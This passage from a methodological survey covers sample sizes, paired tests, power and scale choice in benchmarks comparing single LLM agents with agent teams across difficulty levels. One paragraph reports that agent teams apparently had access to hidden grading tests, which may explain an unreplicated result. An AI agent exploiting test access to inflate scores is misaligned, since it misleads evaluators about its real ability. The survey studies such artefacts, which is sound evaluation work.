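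The methods differ when a seed means another pass through the same tasks, as in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment. For the coding agent that scored 31.4% ± 1.0% in ten passes through 500 tasks, the standard error over passes was about 0.3 percentage points. The same figures also give an estimate of the standard error over tasks:

- A standard deviation of 0.010 between passes implies that the conversation part of the variance is about 500 × 0.010² = 0.05 per task.
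- The total variance of a single pass-or-fail score is 0.314 × 0.686 ≈ 0.215, which leaves about 0.165 for differences between tasks.
- With ten passes, the standard error over tasks is √((0.165 + 0.05/10)/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The second standard error is nearly six times the first, although both come from the same 5,000 episodes. The first applies only to those 500 tasks.

Gorsane and colleagues show that the choice of tasks can change the conclusion. They reanalysed an experiment on StarCraft battles, in which four learning algorithms had five training runs on each of 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX did better than VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the difference disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn faster. A stratified bootstrap holds the maps fixed, so its interval doesn't account for the choice of maps. Gorsane and colleagues chose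 the six maps to demonstrate this effect, but they note that six is a typical number for papers in the field.

If the same seeds generate the same worlds at every difficulty level, the evaluator can bootstrap the sweep by resampling whole seeds, which keeps each world's Easy and Hard scores together. Each seed is then one observation for the entire sweep, and the bootstrap keeps the benefit of the paired comparison. For the five invented worlds with a mean drop of 6 points from Easy to Hard, resampling whole seeds gives a standard error of 1.7 for the drop, compared with 5.0 when each level is resampled separately.

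## How many runs are needed, and where to spend them

A research group with a fixed number of episodes has to divide them among difficulty levels, task instances and repeat runs. Researchers disagree about which of these benefits most from extra episodes. The best division depends on how much scores vary by chance and how small a difference the group needs to detect.

### How far identical experiments disagree

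Much of the evidence on run-to-run variation comes from single agents. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at repairing software faults by running three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each of the twelve configurations, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A researcher who ran two agents once each could therefore report a 3-point improvement even if the agents were equally good.

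Those scores are averages over 500 tasks, but a cell in a difficulty sweep has far fewer. The median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. It would be about 4.3 points with 60 similar tasks (1.5 × √(500/60)) and 7.5 points with 20.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports 1,902 runs by groups of up to sixteen coding agents, with ten runs in most cells. It gives a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points for a single cell's success rate. The study also collected runs twice, with identical instructions, for 27 configurations of each of two tasks. In one task, each agent wrote consecutive steps of a calculation, and the number of messages per run did not differ significantly between the two collections in any configuration. In the other, the agents had to piece together a specification from parts they held separately, and the number of messages differed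 significantly in 13 of the 27 configurations. One of these had 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other. A pilot study on one task is therefore a poor guide to how much a team will vary on another.

### An 18-point gap between methods that were not yet active

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy set out to compare two ways for agents to learn from failed attempts at their 100 customer-service tasks. After each failure, the software stored the agent's last three actions. With the *pull* method, the next attempt began with a summary of these records. With the *intercept* method, the software added a warning whenever the agent repeated a stored action. In a third condition, the software stored the records but never used them. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted every task twice under each condition.

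On the first attempt the store was empty, so neither method could help or harm. The success rates still differed, as these gaps in percentage points show:

| First attempt | First seed | Second seed | Pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 (−1 to +15) |
| No sharing minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 (−2 to +12) |
| Pull minus no sharing | +8 | −3 | +2.5 (not given) |

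The 18-point gap was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference.) Researchers who ran only the first seed could have concluded that pull was the better method, based on attempts in which it did nothing. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had suspected that pull's software affected the first attempt by running an extra step on every turn, even though that step changed nothing. They withdrew this explanation when the gap disappeared at the second seed. On the second attempt of the first seed, when the records were in use, all three conditions succeeded on 54% of tasks.

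They also compared each condition with a repeat of itself on 30 tasks, found gaps of 0 to 3.3 points, and concluded that randomness in the model's service contributes at most 3 points. Thirty tasks are too few to support that conclusion, because if two runs disagree on about 30% of tasks, as they did in the main experiment, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of √(0.3/30), or 10 points.

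Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then listed ten published gains from coordination methods. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of the interval for the cleanest comparison (no sharing against intercept), and one more was between 12 and 15. They present the list as motivation, not a verdict, because the published experiments used other models, tasks, measures and sample sizes, the selection was not systematic, and any of the gains may be real in its own setting. They also admit that the list compares results across settings, which their paper argues against.

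The ten gains come from only eight papers. The 12-point limit applies to an experiment with 200 pairs of attempts. Four times as many pairs would halve the width of the interval, so a large enough study can reliably detect a gain of 5 points.

### Comparing two teams on the same tasks

The gaps in the table come from paired comparisons, in which both methods attempt the same tasks. At the first seed, pull succeeded where intercept failed on 27 tasks, the reverse happened on 9, and the outcomes matched on 64. The gap is (27 − 9)/100 = 18 points, and only the 36 tasks with different outcomes are evidence of which method is better. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that succeeded on any of those 36 tasks. A split at least as lopsided as 27 to 9, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.4%. This calculation is the exact form of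 *McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results. Multiplying the probability by three, the number of comparisons, gives the corrected 0.012.

The standard error of a paired gap g between two systems over n tasks is √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the systems disagree. For a given gap, the comparison is more precise when they disagree on fewer tasks. *SudoBench* (2026) tests agents on 45 scenarios about authorisation. Its minimum detectable effect is about 18.5 points if two systems disagree on 10 scenarios and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45.

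Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. The reduction may be smaller for teams, as the ratio is about 1.6 in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's calculations. Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size from a standard calculator and scaling it down for pairing. With several common tools, this shortcut gives 515 questions for distinguishing success rates of 65% and 60% when the models' results have a correlation of 0.3, but the correct number is 1,028.

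Pairing works only if both teams face the same task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a planned experiment that would have given one system a modified copy of the code and the other the original, under the same task label. The teams being compared can also share more than the task. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) generates the first round of a three-agent discussion once per task and seed, then continues it under each style of leadership, so a lucky first round can't favour one style.

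Some paired experiments can't show a significant improvement, however good the method is. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested methods that replace an agent's answer when confidence in it is low, using 60 arithmetic problems. Even if every disagreement favours the new method, McNemar's test needs six disagreements to reach significance (five give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031), so a gain of less than 10 percentage points on 60 problems can't be significant. The agent had made only four errors that a replacement could correct, so even a perfect method would have failed the test. The same limit applies to the easy end of a difficulty sweep. If one team solves 57 of 60 mazes, another team can improve on at most three of them, which is too few to show that it is better.

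Sethi also checked whether the methods had ever acted and found that three of them replaced no answers on any of the 60 problems, so their scores did not test the idea. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy similarly looked only at second attempts on tasks where the first had failed, which guaranteed that the store held records. This left 8 to 17 disagreements per comparison, too few to detect a medium-sized effect.

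### What 600 episodes can detect

The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two teams with success rates near 0.5 and n episodes each on different tasks, the minimum detectable effect is roughly

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25/n)

The square root is the standard error of the difference. The factor 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant.

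Kaliyev and Maryanskyy turned the calculation round and worked out how many tasks each team must attempt. They assumed a starting success rate of 50% and, for the paired design, disagreement on 32% of tasks:

| True difference (points) | Tasks per team, separate samples | Tasks per team, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 | 388 | 249 |
| 15 | 170 | 110 |
| 20 | 93 | 61 |
| 25 | 58 | 38 |

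Their benchmark has only 114 public tasks in this category, so a paired design with one pass through the tasks can detect a 15-point difference but not a 10-point one.

Now suppose a group can afford 600 episodes for two teams, divided equally among the levels. The table gives the minimum detectable effect at any one level, using the same 32% disagreement for the paired column:

| Difficulty levels | Episodes per cell | Different tasks | Same tasks |
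|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 11 points | 9 points |
| 2 | 150 | 16 points | 13 points |
| 3 | 100 | 20 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 60 | 26 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 30 | 36 points | 29 points |

With 20 episodes per cell, the number ALEM uses for open-weight models, the figure for pass-or-fail scores on different tasks would be 44 points.

A small experiment also exaggerates the differences it finds. Suppose the true difference between two teams at one of five levels is 5 points. With 60 episodes per cell, the standard error of the difference is 9.1 points, so only an observed gap of at least 18 points is significant. About 8.5% of such experiments would find a significant gap, and it would always be more than three times the true size. In about one in fourteen of these, the worse team would appear to be ahead.

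Extra levels reduce sensitivity much less if the question concerns the sweep as a whole. Averaged over all levels, each team still has 300 episodes, and the minimum detectable effect stays at 11 points regardless of the number of levels. To test whether one team's score falls with difficulty, the group can fit a straight line to that team's scores across all levels. The smallest detectable fall from the easiest level to the hardest is then 16 points with two levels, 20 with three and 23 with five. Two levels give the most sensitive test but can't show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. A third level gives a rough check, and five are worth using mainly when the shape of the curve matters.

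Showing that one team declines faster than another takes more data, because the errors of the two declines add up. With the same 600 episodes, the difference between the declines must be about 23 points to be detectable with two levels, 28 with three and 32 with five. Many studies that compare a team with a single agent across difficulty levels need this calculation, which favors few levels with many episodes in each.

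### New tasks or repeat runs

Sixty episodes in a cell could be 60 mazes attempted once each, 20 mazes attempted three times each or 12 mazes attempted five times each. With the variances from the earlier maze example (0.10 between mazes and 0.15 between conversations), the standard error of a team's score would be 6.5, 8.7 or 10.4 points, respectively. A generator can easily produce new mazes, so one conversation per maze is best.

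The choice of design matters less in a paired comparison. If both teams have the same chance of success on each maze, the difficulty of the mazes cancels out and all three designs give a standard error of 7.1 points for the difference. If one team's advantage varies from maze to maze, using more mazes is again better.

Hand-written tasks are expensive, which changes the calculation. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precise score for the money:

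best number of runs = √((variance between runs / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

With the maze variances and a task that costs 20 times as much to write as to run, this gives √(1.5 × 20) ≈ 5.5 runs per task. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, results varied much less between runs, and repeat runs were worthwhile only if a new problem cost at least about 3.5 times as much as a run. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. In the maze example they would narrow it by 37%, so repeats may be worth more for teams whose conversations vary a lot. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task to estimate the two variances. The rest of the budget should usually go to new tasks.

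Jarmak gives repeat runs a larger role and considers three per configuration a workable minimum, after an experiment in which one system initially led another by 0.054 on five coding tasks. With three repeats, the lead fell to 0.0035 (interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and one task's apparent gain of 0.300 disappeared. The repeats showed that one run had been unlucky, but Jarmak notes that the conclusion covers only those five tasks.

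When the tasks are fixed, repeat runs are the only way to reduce the remaining uncertainty, and an evaluator can choose which tasks to repeat. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the average score over 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, using only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. The second runs show how often two runs of the same task disagree, and if few do, a narrower interval around the average is justified. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 runs picked at random, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

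*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes running a small pilot on every task, then adding more repeats on the tasks whose outcomes vary most. If a team always solves half of the mazes and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others, running every repeat on the uncertain half would halve the variance of its average score compared with spreading the repeats evenly. Variation in real results can be nearly as uneven. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for single agents, repeat runs gave identical results for 86.6% of the 733 model-task combinations, and eight tasks accounted for most of the variation.

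Testing alternative wordings of the instructions uses runs from the same budget. In an analysis of MMLU, Messing recommended using all the available questions before adding new wordings. A second wording may be worth adding earlier in a team benchmark where one paragraph of instructions can change the outcome.

### Several levels, several chances of a false result

Comparing two equally good teams at each of five difficulty levels gives a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to 1%, which raises the minimum detectable effect with 60 episodes per cell from 26 to 31 percentage points.

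The *Holm* and *Benjamini–Hochberg* corrections are less strict. Holm sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of any false positive, but it can accept more results. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 5%/5, and accepts the results with the k smallest p-values. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, Bonferroni accepts one result, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

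Researchers can also run fewer significance tests. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) excludes any comparison with fewer than 20 disagreements before applying the Holm correction. For a difficulty sweep, researchers can plan a single test of either the average difference or the trend.

A result that is significant after correction can still fail to repeat, as pull's 18-point lead did. Destefanis and Aste reported a similar case in eight-agent teams where two agents held contradictory rules. When the teams could not share working files, those without a leader succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and those with a named coordinator in 6 of 10, with a corrected p-value of 0.046. In a later replication, teams without a leader succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and those with a coordinator in 21 of 32. The replication also moved the hidden tests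 out of the agents' reach, so chance may not fully explain the change. Destefanis and Aste attribute the original gap to the agents' access to those tests.

### Vals AI's comparison of single agents and teams

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a careful but expensive experiment. Two models built 50 web applications from written specifications, once as a single agent and once as a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent could delegate work to up to five others at a time. The score is the share of an application's interface tests that pass.

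| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per application, single agent and team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 and $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 and $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 and $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 and $122 |

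Only the 7.3-point gain was significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons. The other three results don't show that teams are useless, because the interval widths imply minimum detectable effects of about 4 to 7 points, and the interval for Opus at maximum effort includes gains of up to 8 points.

These effects are much smaller than the 600-episode table suggests 50 tasks could detect. With pass-or-fail scores and 32% disagreement, 50 pairs could detect only differences of about 22 points or more. Vals AI could detect smaller differences because it scored each application by the share of tests passed and compared setups on the same applications. Running each setup only once is not a serious flaw, since the differences between applications already include the noise of individual runs. However, a disturbance that affected a whole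 pass, such as a change in the model's service, would go unnoticed.

Halving the interval for Opus at maximum effort would take 200 applications and raise the cost of running both setups from $7,300 to about $29,000.

### When a few runs are enough

Researchers with expensive agents often reply that they are looking for large effects, which don't need hundreds of runs. In Destefanis and Aste's study, for example, teams of two and of four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs of an eight-step calculation, while teams of eight failed all ten. If the true rates were equal, a split of nine successes to none would have a probability of about 0.0001. According to the transcripts, every failed eight-agent run went wrong because the agents responsible for the last two steps had handled rounding differently. But all these runs used one calculation, so they can't show how often eight-agent teams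 fail at other chains of steps.

Even if one team succeeds every time and the other never does, three runs each give a p-value of 0.10, and four runs each give 0.03. Three runs are more informative when each score is an average over many tasks. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) ran a method three times from scratch in which teams revise their own way of working. On one set of coding tasks, the method scored 53.1% with a standard deviation of 1.6, against 42.7% and 1.8 for an ordinary team. The difference of 10.4 points has a standard error of only 1.4. On another benchmark, the lead was 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation problems, a single agent showed the same large decline from easy to hard tasks in all three runs.

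Bjarnason and colleagues' figures suggest that large effects need few runs. At the median spread, an agent needs 36 passes to show a 1-point improvement, nine to show a 2-point improvement and only one to show a 10-point improvement. But each pass through their benchmark is 500 episodes, so these figures don't justify using only ten episodes in a cell.

Researchers do not know the size of the effect beforehand. They could start with a few runs and add more only if the result is unclear, but testing again after every batch at the usual threshold makes false positives more likely. Kotawala reports that a method that remains valid whenever researchers stop needs a threshold about twice as high. A simpler plan is to use the first runs as a pilot to choose the sample size, then draw the conclusion from new runs.

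When runs are expensive, it makes sense to test fewer levels, pair the tasks and use graded scores. A group that can afford only ten runs per cell can look for a collapse, such as the fall from nine successes to none, but it can't distinguish a 10-point decline from no decline.

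## When success falls with difficulty, is coordination what fails?

At least four things other than worse coordination could make success rates fall as tasks get harder, though researchers often take the fall as evidence that agents work together less well. The harder tasks may require reasoning that no agent can do, alone or in a team. They may take more steps, which makes an episode more likely to fail even if the error rate per step stays the same. The team may run out of turns or tokens. Some of the harder instances may also have no solution.

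### Errors that add up over more steps

Suppose a team gets each step of a task right with probability 0.95, and a single wrong step makes the episode fail. The team completes 5 steps with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, 10 steps with probability 0.60 and 20 steps with probability 0.36. Its success rate falls by more than half between 5 and 20 steps, although its probability of getting each step right stays the same.

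The maze benchmark has this structure, because the game ends when the agents step into a wall. Two copies of GPT-4.1 solved 23% of the 6 by 6 mazes, where the solution takes 7 to 9 moves on average. Over eight moves, that is a success rate of 0.23^(1/8) ≈ 0.83 per move. At the same rate per move, the agents would solve 0.23² ≈ 5% of mazes with routes twice as long.

A researcher can test this explanation by converting the success rate p at each level into an implied success rate per step, p^(1/n), where n is the number of steps. If the per-step rate is the same at every level, length alone can explain the decline. The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that agents never repair mistakes. Teams will do better on long tasks than it predicts if they catch errors, and worse if their misunderstandings build up.

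The same arithmetic can widen the gap between a team and a single agent. Suppose the single agent gets each step right with probability 0.98 and the team with probability 0.95:

| Steps | Single agent | Team | Gap in points | Share of the single agent's success that the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 13 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 22 | 27% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 31 | 46% |

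Coordination lowers the success rate of each step by three percentage points at every difficulty level, yet both measures of the gap more than double. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that agents coordinate worse on harder tasks.

### Output limits and puzzles without a solution

A 2025 dispute about single models shows how limits and faulty instances can make a fall in success harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, which they interpreted as a collapse in reasoning.

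Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, co-written with the model Claude Opus. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves to solve, so 15 disks take 32,767. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves about two tokens per move, too few to write out the solution. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen also objected to the scoring of a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the models had lost marks for not solving puzzles that can't be solved.

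Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but they don't explain the whole curve. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around ten disks, and the ten-disk solution takes 1,023 moves, which fit within the limit. One model also failed the river crossing with only three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized one.

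Accumulating errors could explain some of the rest. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the 8-disk puzzle (255 moves) 77% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle (4,095 moves) 2% of the time. A constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse when the number of moves grows this fast.

### Thirty tasks graded by the communication they need

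Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, make the most direct case that coordination is what fails. Their benchmark, published in March, has 30 computing tasks. Each agent holds an equal share of the data, and every agent must submit the answer. There are ten tasks at each of three levels:

- **Level I, aggregation:** one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number.
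- **Level II, mesh:** each agent depends mainly on its neighbours, for example to compute running totals.
- **Level III, global shuffle:** any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort the whole list.

The communication required grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, at the first two levels, and at a rate between N log N and N² at the third. Teams consisted of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 copies of one of three open-weight models. Each team had up to 100 rounds and communicated by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. The combinations of team size, model and communication method give 54 configurations, each run on 30 tasks, for a total of 1,620 runs. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 62.0% on Level I, 35.1% on Level II and 11.7% on Level III.

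As a baseline, a single agent received all the data and answered directly. Liu and colleagues then calculated how much of its success the team loses:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

With the data for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B solved 96.7% of Level I tasks alone and 82.0% as a team, so the cost is 1 − 82.0/96.7 ≈ 15%. The table shows success rates and costs for this model at four of the six team sizes:

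| Agents | Level I: single | Level I: team | Cost | Level III: single | Level III: team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33% | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The single-agent baseline matters because the total amount of data grows with the team. On Level I, the single agent's score falls from 96.7% on the smallest data set to 20.0% on the largest, with no coordination involved. Without the baseline, a reader could attribute the team's entire decline to the number of agents.

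### A 15-point drop against an 18-point drop

Liu and colleagues argue that coordination drives the fall because the single agent's success rate drops by only about 15 points from Level I to Level III, while the team's drops by more than 18. These numbers are weak support, since the team's drop is just 3 points or so larger than the single agent's.

The remaining difference is also well within the noise. Each configuration ran once, so a model's score at one level and team size is based on about 30 runs (ten tasks, three forms of communication). Averaging over the six team sizes gives 180 runs per level. Even if these were all independent, each drop would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between the two drops would have a standard error of nearly 6 points.

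The 18-point figure comes from a summary of all the runs, in which GPT-OSS-120B's teams score 27.4% on Level I and 8.8% on Level III. In the comparison with the single agent, they average 45.7% and 13.2%, a drop of 32.5 points. The larger drop would be much better evidence, but the two sets of scores should agree and don't. For teams of two, the average is 61.7% in the comparison and 34.4% in the summary. The form of communication can't explain this, because the model's Level I average is 34.9% even with direct messages, which suit it best. In both sets, the teams fall below the single agent by a larger percentage of its score on Level III than on Level I (82% against 57% using the summary, 73% against 28% using the comparison).

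The paper also defines success both as the share of agents that submit the right answer and as every agent being right. The scores for individual tasks fit only the first definition. With one run at each of six team sizes, all-or-nothing scoring could produce only multiples of one sixth, such as 50% or 67%, but the scores include 52%, 70% and 99%. A team in which 97 of 100 agents are right therefore scores 97%. Under the stricter definition, the larger teams would score lower and their coordination costs would be higher.

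Some tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to communication. DeepSeek-V3.1's teams scored 6% on a Level I checksum, but 31% on a Level III task about connections in a graph. They scored zero on five of the ten Level III tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute four of those failures to the need for precise calculation over all the data. A single agent might fail at these too, but the paper doesn't give a single-agent baseline for each task. Ten tasks per level is also a small sample when the tasks vary this much, and the standard error over tasks for DeepSeek-V3.1 on Level I is about 11 points.

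The logs are more direct evidence. Of about 300 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, roughly half failed. In 112 runs an agent submitted before it had heard from enough others, and in 90 the agents submitted different answers. In 86 an agent had received all the data and still miscalculated, a mistake that an agent working alone could equally make. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

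### What happens to pairs as mazes grow

In the maze study, Davidson and colleagues ran 32 models 100 times in each of three settings: alone with the full map, alone with two half-maps, and paired with a copy of themselves. Alone with the full map, half of the models solved nearly every maze. Splitting the map lowered the graded score of about a third of the models, and working in a pair lowered it for almost all of them. GPT-4.1-mini, an extreme case, can solve the mazes alone, but its pairs reached the goal in only 1% of episodes.

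One experiment is hard to explain unless coordination had been failing. The much stronger model o3 wrote the opening message to GPT-4.1-mini, and a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini then took o3's place. This message substantially raised the pair's score. It set out a clear coordinate system but couldn't give away the route, because o3 had seen only half of the map. The two weaker agents reasoned no better than before, so poor communication must have caused many of their earlier failures.

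That result applies to 6 by 6 mazes, and it is less clear whether coordination also explains the decline on larger ones. Davidson and colleagues tested single agents on six sizes from 4 by 4 to 18 by 18. With half-maps, most models' scores fell sharply above 6 by 6, though GPT-5 and o3 did well up to 12 by 12. They tested pairs only for selected strong models, at sizes 6, 8 and 10, and every pair except GPT-5's declined considerably. The clearest sign of failing coordination would be a model that stays strong alone but declines in a pair. GPT-5 stays strong in both settings, and most models decline even alone.

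The experiment on wall density can't show whether coordination fails, because each model worked alone. It ran three models from the GPT-4.1 family on 6 by 6 mazes with 0 to 75% walls, about 30 times per setting. With half-maps, all three did worse as the density increased.

The turn limit does not explain the gap on 6 by 6 mazes. Conversations usually ended within 20 to 40 messages, and few failures came from reaching the 50-turn limit. In larger mazes, agents must agree on more moves, so the limit's effect there would need to be checked separately. Scoring errors can also lower the measured success rate. GPT-5's few failures happened because the software didn't recognise coordinates written in the form "r1c2".

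### How the scale decides the verdict

Whether a team declines more than a single agent can depend on how the researcher measures a decline. The following success rates are invented, but their drops match the 15 and 18 points in Liu and colleagues' argument:

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easy level | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Success rate, hard level | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Drop in percentage points | 15 | 18 |
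| Drop as a share of the easy score | 16% | 30% |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.56 | 0.73 |

The team's success rate falls more in percentage points and in proportion, but the single agent's falls more in log-odds. The *odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The single agent's odds fall from 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 0.80/0.20 = 4, a factor of 4.75. The team's fall from 1.5 to 0.72, a factor of about 2.1. The single agent fails four times as often on the hard level, while the team's failures rise by less than half.

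*Logistic regression* is the usual way to test this with pass-or-fail scores. The model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × hard + b₂ × team + b₃ × hard × team

where "hard" is 1 on the hard level and 0 on the easy one, and "team" is 1 for the team and 0 for the single agent. The last term is the *interaction*. It measures how much the effect of difficulty differs between the two. Fitting the invented rates gives b₀ = 2.94, b₁ = −1.56, b₂ = −2.54 and b₃ = 0.83. The interaction is positive because the team loses less in log-odds than the single agent does.

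The standard error of b₃ is the square root of the sum of 1/(n × p × (1 − p)) over the four cells. With n = 100 episodes per cell, it is 0.60, so an interaction of 0.83 would not be significant. Detecting an interaction of that size with 80% power would take about 400 episodes per cell. Detecting the difference of three percentage points that gives the opposite verdict would take about 6,000. If several episodes share a task, the regression also has to cluster its standard errors by task.

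Each scale suits a different idea of how a team fails. Percentage points show how many more tasks go unsolved. Proportions fit if a team must both be able to do the task and coordinate, because its success rate is then the single agent's rate multiplied by the chance that coordination works. Log-odds match item response theory, in which difficulty is subtracted from ability. The researcher should choose a scale before seeing the results. The choice matters less if the team beats the single agent on easy tasks and loses to it on hard ones, because the team then declines more on all three scales.

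By this standard, SILO-BENCH provides better evidence than the comparison of 15 and 18 points suggests. Teams of GPT-OSS-120B lose more than the single agent on all three scales, whichever set of team scores is used. But each level has only ten tasks, so a regression that clusters by task might not confirm the difference.

### Games in which teams gain most near the end

A team can also have its largest advantage on the hardest tasks. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. Each game's successive levels combine its rules into harder puzzles (*Schema*, 2026). The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that shared notes and results through common files. Park and colleagues ran a single agent 64 times on each of 25 games, and teams of three and of five agents 20 times each.

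A team succeeds if any of its members finishes the game, so even agents that ignored one another would do better than a single agent. Park and colleagues therefore compared each team with the best of k independent attempts. If s of n single attempts succeeded, the chance that k of them drawn at random include a success is

1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In one game, called FT09, 6 of 64 attempts succeeded, which gives 25.9% for three independent agents. Teams of three that communicated succeeded 90% of the time.

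The table shows how often groups of five got within a given number of levels of finishing, averaged over all games:

| Levels from finishing | Communicating team | Five independent agents | Ratio | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 1.2 | 11.3 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 12.8% | 1.8 | 10.1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 6.3 | 1.06 |
| 0 (finished) | 8.0% | 2.2% | 3.6 | 5.8 | 1.35 |

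Park and colleagues conclude from the ratios that communication helps most where the task is hardest. The log-odds support this conclusion, but the advantage in percentage points shrinks as the task gets harder.

The game LP85 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale. No single agent finished it in 64 attempts, while teams of five finished it in 65% of theirs. By the Wilson method, 0 out of 64 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.7%. At that rate, at least one of five independent agents would finish about 25% of the time, well below the 43% lower limit for the teams' success rate. But the gains come from few games, as teams of five finished only four of the 25 at least once. Park and colleagues deliberately chose a model that struggles with these games, and note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily.

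They attribute the gains to sharing confirmed progress. Suppose a game has two stages. Agent A needs 2 hours for the first and 8 for the second, while agent B needs 7 and 3. Alone, each takes 10 hours. If A shares its solution to the first stage and B then solves the second, they take 5 hours in total. The more stages a game has, the more often a different agent can make the next breakthrough.

This works only if the agents can tell which discoveries are correct. ARC-AGI-3 shows them when they have completed a level, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 often gives no reliable signal of success. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of tasks, compared with 62.4% for the better of two independent attempts. That comparison involved only two team runs, so the small difference means little. Each agent also needs enough moves to explore. When five agents had to split one agent's budget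 of moves on LP85, they got no further than the first level and did worse than a single agent with the whole budget.

The maze and ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible. In the maze, each agent lacks half of the map, so it depends on its partner even in easy instances. In ARC-AGI-3, every agent sees the whole game and could in principle finish it alone. Adding teammates there means more agents searching, which helps most when a single search usually fails.

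### Six benchmarks with gains and losses

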